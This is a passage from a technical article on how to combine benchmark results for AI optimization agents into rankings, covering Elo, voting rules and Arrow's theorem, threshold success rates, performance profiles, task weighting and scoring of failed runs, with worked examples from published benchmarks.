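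Elo ratings depend on the order of matches. This makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over the years, but the tasks in a benchmark have no natural order. Designers can average the ratings over many random orders, as *Elo Uncovered* (2023) does with 1,000 simulated matches between two models, or fit a Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't depend on match order. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) shows that sequential Elo eventually finds the true ranking if all pairs are equally likely to meet and the players' strengths are sufficiently consistent. Without such conditions, it may get the ranking wrong even when a true one exists.

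### Arrow's theorem

The reversal of A and C is an instance of a general problem in voting. If we treat each task as a voter who ranks the agents, combining the rankings is the same problem as holding an election. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more candidates, no rule that turns voters' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universality:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
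- **Pareto efficiency:** if one agent beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single task decides the overall order regardless of the others.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two agents depends only on which of them wins on each task, and not on any third agent.

The average rank violates the last condition. Gordienko and colleagues ranked language models by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length, and found violations in 44 of 57 school subjects. In one subject, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

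Pairwise majority avoids such reversals by ranking one agent above another if it wins on more tasks. C beats A on two tasks out of three, however many others enter. But the majorities can form a cycle. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, use an example with nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
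| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |

Agent X beats agent Y by 6 to 3, Y beats agent Z by 7 to 2, and Z beats X by 5 to 4, so no ranking of the three is consistent with all of these results.

Colombo and colleagues propose the Kemeny consensus for such cases. It is the order of agents with the fewest disagreements with the tasks' rankings, where each pair of agents that a task ranks the other way counts as one disagreement. If the pairwise majorities form a consistent order, the Kemeny consensus is that order. For the five agents A to E, it is C, A, B, D, E, with 5 disagreements out of a possible 30, so C stays first. Swapping A and C would give 6 disagreements.

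When there is a cycle, the Kemeny consensus violates independence too. In the nine-task example, the consensus ranking is X, Y, Z, with 10 disagreements. If Y drops out, Z moves ahead of X because Z beats X head to head. Finding the consensus is also computationally hard for long lists of agents, so Colombo and colleagues approximate it with the Borda count, which brings back the reversal of A and C in the example.

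Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, measured how often this problem occurs. They started with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard, added the other 28 one at a time and counted how often an addition changed the order. The order changed 8.0 times on average under the Borda count and 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, which ranks systems by the number of opponents they beat by majority minus the number that beat them. It never changed under the mean score, because each system's score is independent of the others. However, the Copeland rule left six ties on GLUE, while the Borda count left none.

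### Diverse tasks make rankings less stable

If all tasks ranked the agents identically, new entrants could not change the order of the old ones. Zhang and Hardt argue that real benchmarks have to trade diversity against stability. They measure diversity on a scale from 0, where all tasks produce the same ranking, to 1, where the rankings have nothing in common. For benchmarks that use win rates, they measure instability by ranking only the top fifth of the models, then searching for the set of other models whose inclusion changes that ranking most.

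Zhang and Hardt tested 11 benchmarks by choosing entrants to disrupt the rankings as much as possible. On more than half of them, at least one top model could move by half the length of the list or more. More diverse benchmarks tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.61 between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order. These are worst cases, since entrants aren't normally chosen this way. Zhang and Hardt also had to estimate missing scores, which may have weakened the correlation.

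Benchmarks that average scores showed a stronger correlation, 0.96, but in a different test. That test replaced some of the correct answers on a task with random ones, which shrinks all score differences on that task by the same factor. Optimization tasks usually have no answer key, but changing a task's unit has the same effect on a raw mean, so this result is another case of accidental weights.

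On Zhang and Hardt's scale, the three-agent example has a diversity of 0.89. Chen and colleagues' nine tasks with Claude Opus 5 have a diversity of about 0.4, or about 0.6 without TPE, which came last on every task.

### When a consistent ranking is possible

Gordienko and colleagues reply that Arrow's universality condition is stronger than a benchmark needs, because a rule only has to work for the sets of rankings that occur, not every conceivable one. They identify three conditions under which pairwise majority produces a consistent order and meets Arrow's other conditions. The first two require an odd number of voters, which are metrics in their study but could also be tasks.

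The first condition is that the rankings are single-peaked, which means we can place the agents along a line so that, on every task, results get worse as we move away from the best agent in either direction. The order C, A, B, D, E meets this condition for the five agents in the example. On packing and routing, C is best and results get worse from left to right. On runtime, B is best, and results get worse from B to A to C on one side and from B to D to E on the other.

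The second condition is that every subset of at least three agents can be split into two groups so that, on each task, every agent in one group beats every agent in the other. The third is that any two rankings differ in the order of at most one pair of agents.

Gordienko and colleagues tested these conditions on small sets of language models across the 57 MMLU subjects. With three measures of accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked in 99.98% of cases. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, they were single-peaked in 39.8% of cases, although the majorities still formed a consistent order in 80.8%. Agreement is therefore much more common among measures of the same ability than among measures of competing goals.

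Optimization suites probably resemble the second group, since packing circles and speeding up a program call for different skills. Chen and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5 fail all three conditions. With single-peaked rankings, for example, only the two agents at the ends of the line can come last, but if we leave out TPE, three agents do: Heuresis on parameters, Beam Search on tokens and Sequential Search on the time to generate text. The majorities still form a consistent order: AutoScientists, Sequential Search, Arbor, GEAR, Beam Search, Heuresis, TPE. This order is somewhat fragile, because Sequential Search beats Arbor by only 5 tasks to 4.

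Gordienko and colleagues found the same pattern in a further test on 80 datasets from OpenML, a repository of machine-learning experiments. Only four datasets met one of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent majority order. In another 21, one model beat every other even though the full ranking contained a cycle. So a designer can't assume that the conditions hold for optimization tasks, but checking the majorities directly is easy once the results are available. Adding an agent can create a new cycle, so the designer has to repeat the check for each new entrant.

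### Scaling between the best and worst entrant

Min-max scaling keeps the size of differences but still depends on who enters. On each task, the best entrant gets 1, the worst gets 0 and the others fall in between in proportion to their raw scores. This is the gap closed with the worst entrant as the baseline and the best as the reference. In the example, the means are:

| Agents entered | A | B | C |
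|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

B overtakes C when D and E enter. Before that, B had the worst packing and the worst route, so it scored 0 on both tasks. E is worse on both, which raises B's scores to 0.56 and 0.53.

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) uses this method to compare ten language models on four Kaggle competitions. Pinchuk notes that the scores depend on the range of results in each setting. In a competition to predict which bank customers will leave, the best model had a median score of 0.928 at the longest time limit. Most of the leading models were close behind, but one got only 0.813. A model with 0.924 would score 0.97 on the min-max scale. If the 0.813 model hadn't entered and the next worst had 0.920, the same result would score 0.50. A single bad entrant therefore has the same effect as a weak baseline.

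Pinchuk scales the results for each of three time limits separately, then uses each model's best scaled score in each competition. In the bank competition, MiniMax-M2.1 led at 240 seconds with 0.9267 and GPT OSS 120B led at 1,200 seconds with 0.9280. Both get a scaled score of 1, although GPT OSS 120B's result is better.

### Rating agents against a frozen pool

A designer can prevent new entrants from changing the order of old ones by rating every agent against the same fixed opponents. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) does this for game-playing programs. It keeps the opponents' ratings fixed and finds the rating at which a new program's expected score equals its actual score. Other new programs don't enter the calculation.

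The method adds one imaginary draw against an opponent of average strength, which keeps the rating finite for a program that wins or loses every match. If all opponents were rated 1,000, a program that won all of its 10 matches would get 1,529, and one that won all of its 100 matches would get 1,921. The rating of an undefeated program therefore depends on how many matches it played. A program can also take first place without beating the previous leader, because it only needs a higher rating.

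An optimization benchmark could do the same by storing the results of a fixed set of agents on every task. These results would serve as reference values, and the choice of agents would affect the ranking. As with percentiles, two new agents that both beat every stored result would get the same rating.

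## Counting the tasks on which a target is reached

A designer can also keep new entrants from changing the order of old ones by setting a fixed target on each task and counting how many targets an agent reaches. If *z*ₜ is the agent's normalized score on task *t* and *p* is the threshold, the success rate over *T* tasks is

$$R(p)=\frac{1}{T}\,\#\{t : z_t\ge p\}.$$

Kaggle's medals work this way, with a place in the human field as the target. In the three-agent example, we can set the threshold on gap closed:

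| Gap closed required | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A and B |
| 90% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A |
| 91% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | C |
| 92% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | all tied |
| 100% | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B |

Each agent has the highest count, with no tie, at one of these thresholds. Raising the threshold from 90% to 91% lowers A's count by two tasks, because its radii would have to sum to 2.455 instead of 2.45 and its route would have to be 2 units shorter.

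The success rate turns a continuous objective into pass or fail, so it ignores all differences on the same side of the threshold. With the threshold at 91%, A and B both fail the packing task, although A has closed 90% of the gap and B only 60%. B's runtime of 0.1 seconds counts the same as a runtime of 2 seconds would.

### GSO: 95% of a human's speed

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), one of the benchmarks whose reference solutions Chen and colleagues retimed, has 102 tasks taken from the histories of ten public software projects. Each task starts from the code as it was before a developer made it faster, and the agent has to find its own speedup. On each test, the agent's relative speed is the running time of the developer's version divided by that of the agent's. The agent succeeds if its code is correct and the harmonic mean of these relative speeds is at least 0.95. Shetty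 and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a huge gain on one test can't hide a slowdown on another. For example, if the relative speeds on two tests are 0.1 and 1,000, the geometric mean is 10, while the harmonic mean is 0.2.

GSO measures against the human's version because the original programs leave different amounts of room for improvement and speedups over the original vary between machines. The GSO paper reports that the success rate hardly depends on the machine, as long as it has enough processors and memory. The paper doesn't argue for the 95% threshold in particular, and GSO's leaderboard page calls it a default that can serve as "a knob for difficulty". A threshold below 100% makes sense because timings are noisy, and at 100% an exact copy of the human's change would fail about half the time.

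Reaching 95% of the human's speed is different from closing 95% of the gap. If the human's version is *h* times as fast as the original, an agent at a fraction *p* of the human's speed has closed

$$\frac{h-1/p}{h-1}$$

of the gap. With *p* at 0.95, that is 98.7% for a human speedup of 5×, but only 73.7% for a speedup of 1.2×, the minimum that GSO normally requires of a test. The same threshold is therefore more lenient, in terms of gap closed, on tasks where the human gained little.

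The reported score depends heavily on the threshold. When *p* is 0, an agent only needs to write correct code, and Claude 4.0 succeeded on 70% of the tasks in 2025. When *p* is 95%, it succeeded on less than 5%. The best models stayed ahead at every threshold, but the differences between models shrank as the threshold rose. By GSO's winter 2025 update, Claude Opus 4.5 had become the first model to reach a score of 25%.

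The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. GSO publishes a second version of its score that counts a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds. With eight attempts instead of one, o4-mini's rate rose from under 4% to over 12%.

Chen and colleagues compared GSO's official ranking with that of SWE-fficiency, which uses a harmonic mean of speeds relative to an expert. Eight agents appear on both leaderboards, and 9 of their 28 pairs were in opposite orders. The benchmarks also use different tasks, so the scoring rules account for only part of the disagreement.

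### PerfCodeBench: three thresholds side by side

*PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu et al., 2026) reports several success rates for each model. Each of its 1,854 tasks includes a slow baseline program and an optimized reference, and the model has one attempt to write a faster program. One rate counts correct programs that beat the baseline, a second counts those that close at least 80% of the gap between the baseline and the reference, and a third counts those that match or beat the reference. The paper gives no reason for choosing 80%, but reporting all three rates makes the choice matter less.

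| Model | Correct | Faster than baseline | At least 80% of gap closed | Reference or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.25% | 66.72% | 64.26% | 51.82% |
| GPT-5 | 61.81% | 59.55% | 72.91% | 61.60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.55% | 65.75% | 63.17% | 43.23% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.94% | 3.29% | 61.70% | 52.13% |

GPT-5.4 leads all 20 models on the first two rates, and GPT-5 leads on the last two. The columns don't cover the same tasks, so these rankings don't establish that GPT-5.4 is more reliable or that GPT-5 is better at deep optimization. GPT-5's third rate is higher than its second, which would be impossible over the same tasks because a program that closes 80% of the gap has also beaten the baseline. Jing and colleagues describe the last two rates as shares of "comparable tasks" but don't say which tasks those are.

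If these are roughly the tasks that each model solved correctly, we can estimate the rates over all 1,854 tasks by multiplying each rate by the first column. GPT-5 would still match the reference slightly more often than GPT-5.4, on 38.1% of tasks compared with 36.9%, but GPT-5.4 would lead at the 80% threshold, by 45.8% to 45.1%. The problem is clearer with Kimi K2.6, which has the second-highest reference-or-better rate of all the models but wrote a correct program for fewer than 4% of tasks.

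The rates also don't measure how far a program beats the reference. On one task, which selects the highest-scoring items from a list, the baseline took 11.8 seconds, the reference 1.07 seconds and GPT-5.4's program 0.03 seconds, making it 37 times as fast as the reference. On another task, GPT-5.4's program was 1.4 times as fast as the reference. Each program counts as one success.

### Plotting every threshold

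A designer can avoid choosing a single threshold by plotting the success rate at every threshold, as GSO does on its leaderboard page. The graph shows whether one agent has a higher success rate than another at every threshold or, if their curves cross, where the order changes.

In the three-agent example, C ranks first at a threshold of 91%, but the curves show that C reaches more targets than A only when the threshold is above 90% and no higher than 91%. B leads A over a wider range, from 93.75% up to the 123.75% that B reached on runtime.

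The area under such a curve is a score we have already met. A task with 90% of its gap closed counts as a success at every threshold up to 0.9 and as a failure above it, so it contributes 0.9 to the area. If *z*ₜ is the gap closed and the thresholds run from 0 to 1, then

$$\int_0^1 R(p)\,dp=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \min(1,\max(0,z_t)).$$

This area equals the mean gap closed after each task's value is clipped to between 0 and 1. It is 0.913 for A, 0.733 for B and 0.693 for C. Jing and colleagues also publish this mean, which they call correctness-gated relative efficiency, and they score an incorrect program as 0.

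### Dolan and Moré's performance profile

The curves above need a baseline and a reference value for each task. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, draw a similar curve, called a performance profile, using only the results of the solvers being compared. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) mentions earlier versions of the idea but credits Dolan and Moré's paper with making it mainstream. Performance profiles are still among the most widely used tools for comparing optimizers, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026).

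Dolan and Moré wanted a measure that keeps the sizes of differences between solvers, which ranks discard, but that a few hard problems can't dominate, as they can an average running time. They also wanted a better way to handle failures. Leaving out every problem that some solver failed on is unfair to the solvers that succeeded, and including failures in an average requires an arbitrary penalty.

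A profile takes two steps. Let *t*ₚₛ be the time that solver *s* needs for problem *p*. First, divide it by the best time that any solver achieved on that problem:

$$r_{ps}=\frac{t_{ps}}{\min_{s'} t_{ps'}}.$$

The fastest solver gets a ratio of 1, and one that takes three times as long gets 3. Then, for each factor *τ*, compute the share of the *n* problems on which the solver's ratio is at most *τ*:

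$$\rho_s(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{p : r_{ps}\le\tau\}.$$

At *τ* = 1, the curve gives the share of problems on which the solver was fastest. As *τ* grows, the curve levels off at the share of problems it solved at all. A failure never counts as a success, so nobody has to choose a penalty for it. Changing the results on one problem can't move any curve by more than 1/*n*.

Dolan and Moré tried this with four solvers on optimal control and parameter estimation problems. LOQO was fastest on 61% of them. LOQO and MINOS each solved about 70% within four times the best time, but MINOS needed the smallest multiple of the best time to reach 75%. SNOPT was fastest on fewer problems than either, but it solved more than 90% when allowed over 40 times the best time. Someone who needs a quick answer and can switch solvers after a failure might prefer LOQO, while someone who needs an answer every time would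 prefer SNOPT.

For the three-agent example, we invert the ratio on packing, where higher is better:

| Within this factor of the best agent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 1.01 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 1.07 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All packing and routing results are within 7% of the best, so the rest of the graph depends only on runtime. We saw the same mismatch with improvement factors. Profiles work best when a given ratio means about the same on every task, as it may for a set of running times.

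### Removing the best solver can reverse the others

Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, warn against using a profile to rank the solvers behind the leader. They compared three solvers on 207 least-squares problems. The solver ma97 was fastest on 59% of them and diag on 34%. The curve for the third solver, mi35, was below the other two up to a factor of 5, so it looked like the worst. But when they removed ma97 and redrew the graph, mi35 was ahead of diag up to a factor of 10.

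They explain the reversal with five invented problems, where lower numbers are better:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Solver B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Solver C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

With all three solvers, Solver C is within a factor of 2 of the best on 60% of the problems and Solver B on only 40%. Without Solver A, the figures are 60% for C and 100% for B. On problems 4 and 5, B is four times as fast as C, but Solver A is so much faster that neither is within a factor of 2 of it. Removing A makes B the best on these problems, so B is now within the factor of 2 and C still is not.

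A profile therefore shows how often each solver comes close to the best, but not which solver is second best. Gould and Scott suggest removing the leader, redrawing the graph and repeating this until two solvers remain. Drawing a profile with only two agents is a simpler way to compare that particular pair. In our example, agents A and C have identical curves between factors of 1.01 and 25. If we remove B, A is within 1% of the best on all three tasks and C on only two.

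Such reversals violate the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, which average ranks also violate. GSO's success rate has no such reversals because every agent is compared with a fixed human solution.

### Target-attainment curves in COCO

COCO, a platform for comparing numerical optimizers, avoids the same problem by fixing its targets in advance. An optimizer on COCO can only propose a point and see its value, and the platform measures running time by the number of points tried. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, argue for measuring how long an optimizer takes to reach a target rather than how good its result is after a fixed number of points. An optimizer that reaches the target in a seventh as many points as another is seven times as fast, whereas we usually can't tell how much harder it is to reach a final value half as large.

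The platform sets many targets for each problem. One example in the paper uses 51 targets, at distances from the known minimum that run from 100 down to 10⁻⁸ and are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The attainment curve shows, for every budget, the share of all problem-target pairs that the optimizer has reached. Pairs it never reaches stay in the denominator. For instance, random search on a simple five-dimensional function reached almost 20% of the pairs within 5,000 trials.

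Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in a second *COCO* paper, give two reasons for preferring these curves to performance profiles. An optimizer's curve doesn't depend on which other optimizers are in the graph, so readers can compare curves from different publications. The curve also shows which problems were easy or hard, whereas a profile shows only ratios.

Most tasks for AI agents have no known optimum from which to measure such distances. Hansen and colleagues also describe setting targets from the recorded progress of a reference optimizer. The designer chooses several budgets and, for each, takes the easiest target that takes the reference optimizer more than that budget to reach on average. An optimizer that reaches the target within the budget has beaten the reference. An agent benchmark could do the same with budgets in hours or tokens, if it logs when the agent finds each improvement.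 The scores would depend on the reference agent, but new entrants wouldn't change them.

### Reducing a profile to its area

A leaderboard needs one number, so some benchmarks publish the area under the profile, or AUP. MLGym, a suite of 13 tasks ranging from image classification to game theory, is one source of this practice. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) adapts both the profile and the AUP score from MLGym with small changes. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reports MLGym results both as AUP and as the share of tasks on which an agent beats the baseline.

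*LLM-First Search* (2025) gives a formula for AUP that uses the base-10 logarithm of each ratio:

$$\mathrm{AUP}_s=\int_1^{\tau_{\max}}\rho_s(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where *ρ*ₛ(*τ*) is now the share of tasks with log₁₀ *r* ≤ *τ*, and *τ*ₘₐₓ is the point where every curve has reached its final height. On this scale the best agent is at 0, and 1 means a ratio of ten. Taken literally, the formula therefore ignores all differences smaller than tenfold. Starting the area at 0 would include them.

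If the area does start at 0 and every agent solves every task, it equals

$$\tau_{\max}-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\log_{10} r_{ts}.$$

The sum is the logarithm of the product of the ratios, so AUP ranks the agents in the same order as the geometric mean of their improvement factors. In the three-agent example, B gets 1.88, A 1.44 and C 1.27. The best result on each task cancels when we compare two agents, so AUP also avoids the reversal that Gould and Scott describe. Their Solver B stays ahead of Solver C whether or not Solver A is included.

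Curves with different shapes can have the same area. An agent with ratios of 1 and 100 on two tasks has the same area as an agent with ratios of 10 on both, although the first is the best on one task and very poor on the other, while the second is mediocre on both. The profile shows this kind of difference, which also separated LOQO from SNOPT.

Using the area also brings back the penalty for failures that Dolan and Moré avoided. A failed task adds nothing to the area, and neither does a task solved at the largest ratio on the graph, so the penalty depends on where the graph ends. Suppose agent X solves three tasks, and agent Y is ten times as fast on the first two but fails the third. The graph ends at a factor of 10, and Y has the larger area, 0.67 to 0.33. If a third agent then solves one of the tasks in 1,000 times the best time, the graph extends to 1,000 and X has the larger area, 2.33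 to 2.00, even though neither agent's curve has changed. *MLE-Dojo* assigns a failed run a ratio based on the lowest valid score that any model achieved on the task, so its penalty depends on the weakest model that produced a valid result.

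## How the choice of aggregation reorders agents

The methods described so far rank the three example agents in several different orders. Here are the results, grouped by which agent comes first:

| First | Method | Full order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Raw mean, runtime in seconds | A, C, B |
| A | Mean percentile | A, C, B |
| A | Medals, 200 teams per task | A, C, B |
| A | Mean gap closed, clipped or not | A, B, C |
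| A | Min-max scaling | A, C, B |
| A | Targets reached at 90% of the gap | A, C, B |
| A | Average rank after D and E enter | A, then B and C tied |
| B | Raw mean, runtime in milliseconds | B, A, C |
| B | Mean performance value, 1,000 equally strong contestants | B, A, C |
| B | Mean ratio to the best known value, capped at 1 or not | B, A, C |
| B | Mean relative gap | B, A, C |
| B | Arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean of improvement factors | B, A, C |
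| B | Area under the performance profile | B, A, C |
| B | Targets reached at 100% of the gap | B, then A and C tied |
| C | Raw mean, runtime in minutes | C, A, B |
| C | Average rank, Borda count, Bradley-Terry, pairwise majority | C, A, B |
| C | Targets reached at 91% of the gap | C, then A and B tied |
| A and B | Medals, 800 teams per task; targets reached at 50% of the gap | A and B tied, then C |

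B does best when one very large ratio counts in full, because its program runs 20 times as fast as the record and that factor dominates an ordinary mean of ratios. B still leads if we cap the ratios at 1 or use the harmonic mean, where a very large factor has little extra effect. Its packing and route are within about 8% of the record, so on a ratio scale B loses little on the two tasks where it is clearly the weakest agent.

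C leads when the agents are ranked only against each other, because its tiny wins over A on packing and routing outweigh one large loss on runtime. Percentiles also depend only on order, but they put A first because they rank the agents among the human contestants, 70% of whom finish between A and C on runtime.

Agent A ranks first when the aggregation rewards being consistently close to the reference. It has closed at least 90% of the gap on every task, while B and C are each weak on one task.

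Changing only the task weights, with the normalization fixed, also reorders the agents. Suppose the suite score is a weighted mean of gap closed, with weight *w* on runtime and the rest split equally between packing and routing. C leads if *w* is below about 2%, A leads between 2% and 50%, and B leads above 50%. The equal weights used so far put *w* at 33%. Someone who mainly wants fast programs could reasonably choose a weight above 50% and prefer B.

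### A reversal on AgenticBBO-Bench

Such reversals also occur in published results. On *ALE-Bench*, o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro switch order when ranked by rating instead of average performance. On *Accelerate Bench*, GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview switch order when ranked by geometric mean speedup instead of mean time saved.

AgenticBBO-Bench, which Chen and colleagues introduce in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, has another example. Among the methods it tests are two numerical optimizers. GP-BO fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to choose the next candidate, while TuRBO concentrates its search on a region that it adjusts as it goes. Both have normalized scores in four of the benchmark's five task families, all except molecular design:

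| | Numerical functions | Machine-learning settings | Databases | Chip layout | Mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuRBO | 0.592 | 0.387 | 0.660 | 0.438 | 0.519 | 2.75 |
| GP-BO | 0.497 | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.527 | 0.497 | 2.50 |

TuRBO has the higher mean, but GP-BO has the better average rank. The last two columns are calculated from the published family scores. The ranks leave out the optimizers TPE and GIT-BO, but including them could not put TuRBO ahead on average rank. Chen and colleagues don't publish an overall order of this kind, and say they don't construct a single rank across families with different sets of methods.

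TuRBO and GP-BO each win two families. TuRBO leads on the mean because its wins are larger, at 0.095 and 0.129 compared with GP-BO's 0.045 and 0.089. GP-BO leads on average rank because of a third method, a language model that proposes candidates directly and cannot run code. This method scored 0.465 on chip layout, between the two optimizers, so GP-BO's win there puts it two places ahead of TuRBO instead of one. Without the third method, both optimizers would have an average rank of 2.25. The reversal is therefore fragile, especially since each score comes from only two runs per task.

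### Re-ranking the language benchmarks

Colombo and colleagues studied the same problem earlier on benchmarks for language models. They compared the ranking by mean score with a Borda ranking on GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. Both rankings had the same winner on each benchmark. Five of the top ten systems in the Borda ranking had a different position under the mean on GLUE, and seven did on XTREME. None of these systems moved by more than three places, but on XTREME the third-best system by mean score fell to sixth in the Borda ranking.

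The choice mattered far more when they ranked systems on individual test items. On nine datasets for evaluating generated text, they compared the mean with two versions of the Borda count, one that pooled the rankings from all items and one that first combined the items within each metric. The three methods picked three different winners on eight of the nine datasets and never agreed on the top three.

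Rofin and colleagues found that the human baseline on GLUE moved further, rising 13 places to second under two rules that favor first places. The plurality rule counts only the tasks on which a system comes first, and the Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. On SuperGLUE, the human baseline came first under both of these rules and under the Copeland rule. By mean score, models had overtaken the human baseline on both benchmarks, and researchers were discussing whether the benchmarks were saturated. Humans were still best on several individual tasks, which a mean score may not show.

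In other studies, the choice hardly changed the ranking. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long texts, combines three category scores for 26 models with a harmonic mean. Using an arithmetic or geometric mean instead moved no model by more than three places. *FinTrace* (2026), which evaluates 13 models on financial tasks, averages nine normalized metrics. Taking the median instead gave a ranking that correlated 0.974 with the original, where 1 means an identical order.

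These results are consistent with the reversals above. If one agent beats another on every task, none of the means or rank averages can reverse their order. A reversal is possible only if each agent wins on at least one task, and it becomes more likely when the sizes of the wins differ greatly. Optimization suites probably meet both conditions more often than tests whose component scores all have the same limits, because optimization tasks are so different from each other and a single speedup can be 100×.

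### Tasks with a wide spread carry more weight

In a mean, a task on which all agents score about the same can't do much to separate them. To measure how much each task contributes, let *z*ₜ be the agents' normalized scores on task *t*, *S* their suite scores and *T* the number of tasks. The task's share of the variation in the suite scores is

$$w_t=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_t,S)}{T\,\operatorname{Var}(S)}.$$

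Because *S* is the mean of the task scores, these shares add up to 1. Each share would be 1/*T* if every task contributed equally.

AgenticBBO-Bench includes a smaller challenge with one task from each family, on which Chen and colleagues tested seven language models. GPT-6 Astra came first with a published mean of 0.591, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was second with 0.584. The table gives the range of the seven models' scores and each task's share of the variation:

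| Task | Range | Share of variation | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning settings | 0.509–0.617 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.572 |
| Database tuning | 0.032–0.501 | 36% | 0.501 | 0.299 |
| Molecular design | 0.642–0.823 | −8% | 0.642 | 0.823 |
| Numerical function | 0.159–0.664 | 37% | 0.664 | 0.552 |
| Chip layout | 0.125–0.673 | 29% | 0.534 | 0.673 |

All five tasks have the same formal weight, but database tuning contributes six times as much to the differences between models as the machine-learning task. Molecular design contributes negatively because GPT-6 Astra, the overall leader, had the lowest score on it, while the other six models scored between 0.814 and 0.823.

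A designer could even out the spreads by dividing each task's scores by their standard deviation across the models. This would put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, because GPT-6 Astra's poor result on molecular design would count for more. But, like min-max scaling, it would also make the scores depend on which models took part. If GPT-6 Astra had not taken part, the scores on molecular design would have had a range of only 0.009, and the division would have made that range count as much as the range of about 0.5 on the numerical function. Each score comes from a single run, so a difference of 0.009 could easily be noise, and it may well be better to leave such a task with little influence.

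A large change in the implicit weights can leave the order almost unchanged. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) takes the geometric mean of the energy each model uses on seven benchmarks, so that benchmarks with long outputs don't dominate the result. Each benchmark then contributes 9% to 20% of the variation, fairly close to an equal share of 14%. Yet the ranking correlates at 0.985 or higher with one based on the plain sum, presumably because a model that uses a lot of energy on one benchmark tends to do so on the others.

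### Similar tasks count as several votes

Packing and routing rank the three example agents identically, so C comes first on average rank because that ordering is counted twice. If the designer treats the two tasks as one group with the same weight as runtime, all three agents have an average rank of 2.00, and A and B tie at 0.919 on mean gap closed.

Rofin and colleagues show how much grouping measures can change a system's rank. They compared seven language models on accuracy, efficiency and fairness, with four measures of efficiency for each task, including running time and power use. DeBERTa had the highest mean accuracy but needed more computation than the others. It came last in a plain Borda count over all the measures, because efficiency had the most measures. The researchers then gave accuracy a weight of 40% and the other two groups 30% each, regardless of how many measures each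 group contained, and DeBERTa rose to fifth. It came fourth when they first ranked the models within each group and then combined the group rankings with the same weights.

The comparison of TuRBO and GP-BO uses four AgenticBBO-Bench families, which have 24, 25, 6 and 12 tasks. Each family has equal weight, so one database task counts about four times as much as one machine-learning task. If every task counted equally, TuRBO would still lead GP-BO, but GP-BO's lead over the language model without code would shrink from 0.039 to 0.005.

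*OptiCom* (2026), which presents a framework for optimization with language models, gives equal weight to 32 groups of tasks regardless of how many tasks each contains. This prevents a large group from dominating the score, but the designer still has to decide how to group the tasks, for example whether circle packing and block packing are one group or two.

### What a failed run is worth

A benchmark can give a failed run zero, give it the score of some fallback solution, or leave it out. In AgenticBBO-Bench, a molecule that the scorer can't read gets the worst possible value. If the scorer can't turn a chip layout into a legal one, it scores a fixed legal layout instead.

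OR-License reports two scores that show how much the choice of aggregation matters. The first averages the quality of an agent's solutions relative to the expert's, using only solutions that meet all constraints. The second, which Wang and colleagues treat as the main score, averages over all 31 tasks and counts every infeasible solution as zero. The table's last column adds a hypothetical third rule, under which a failure scores half as much as the expert's solution.

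| Model | Feasible | Quality if feasible | All tasks, failure = 0 | All tasks, failure = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9% (10th) | 86.6% (1st) | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6% (3rd) | 85.0% (2nd) | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6% | 100.4% (4th) | 82.9% (3rd) | 91.7% |
| Hy4 preview | 66.5% | 100.6% (2nd) | 66.9% (8th) | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.6% | 101.0% (1st) | 63.2% (10th) | 81.9% |

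Grok 4.6 goes from tenth of 11 models to first when failures count as zero, and GLM-5.3-Flash goes from first to tenth.

If *F* is the share of feasible solutions, *Q* their mean quality and *f* the value of a failure, the score over all tasks is

$$F\,Q+(1-F)\,f.$$

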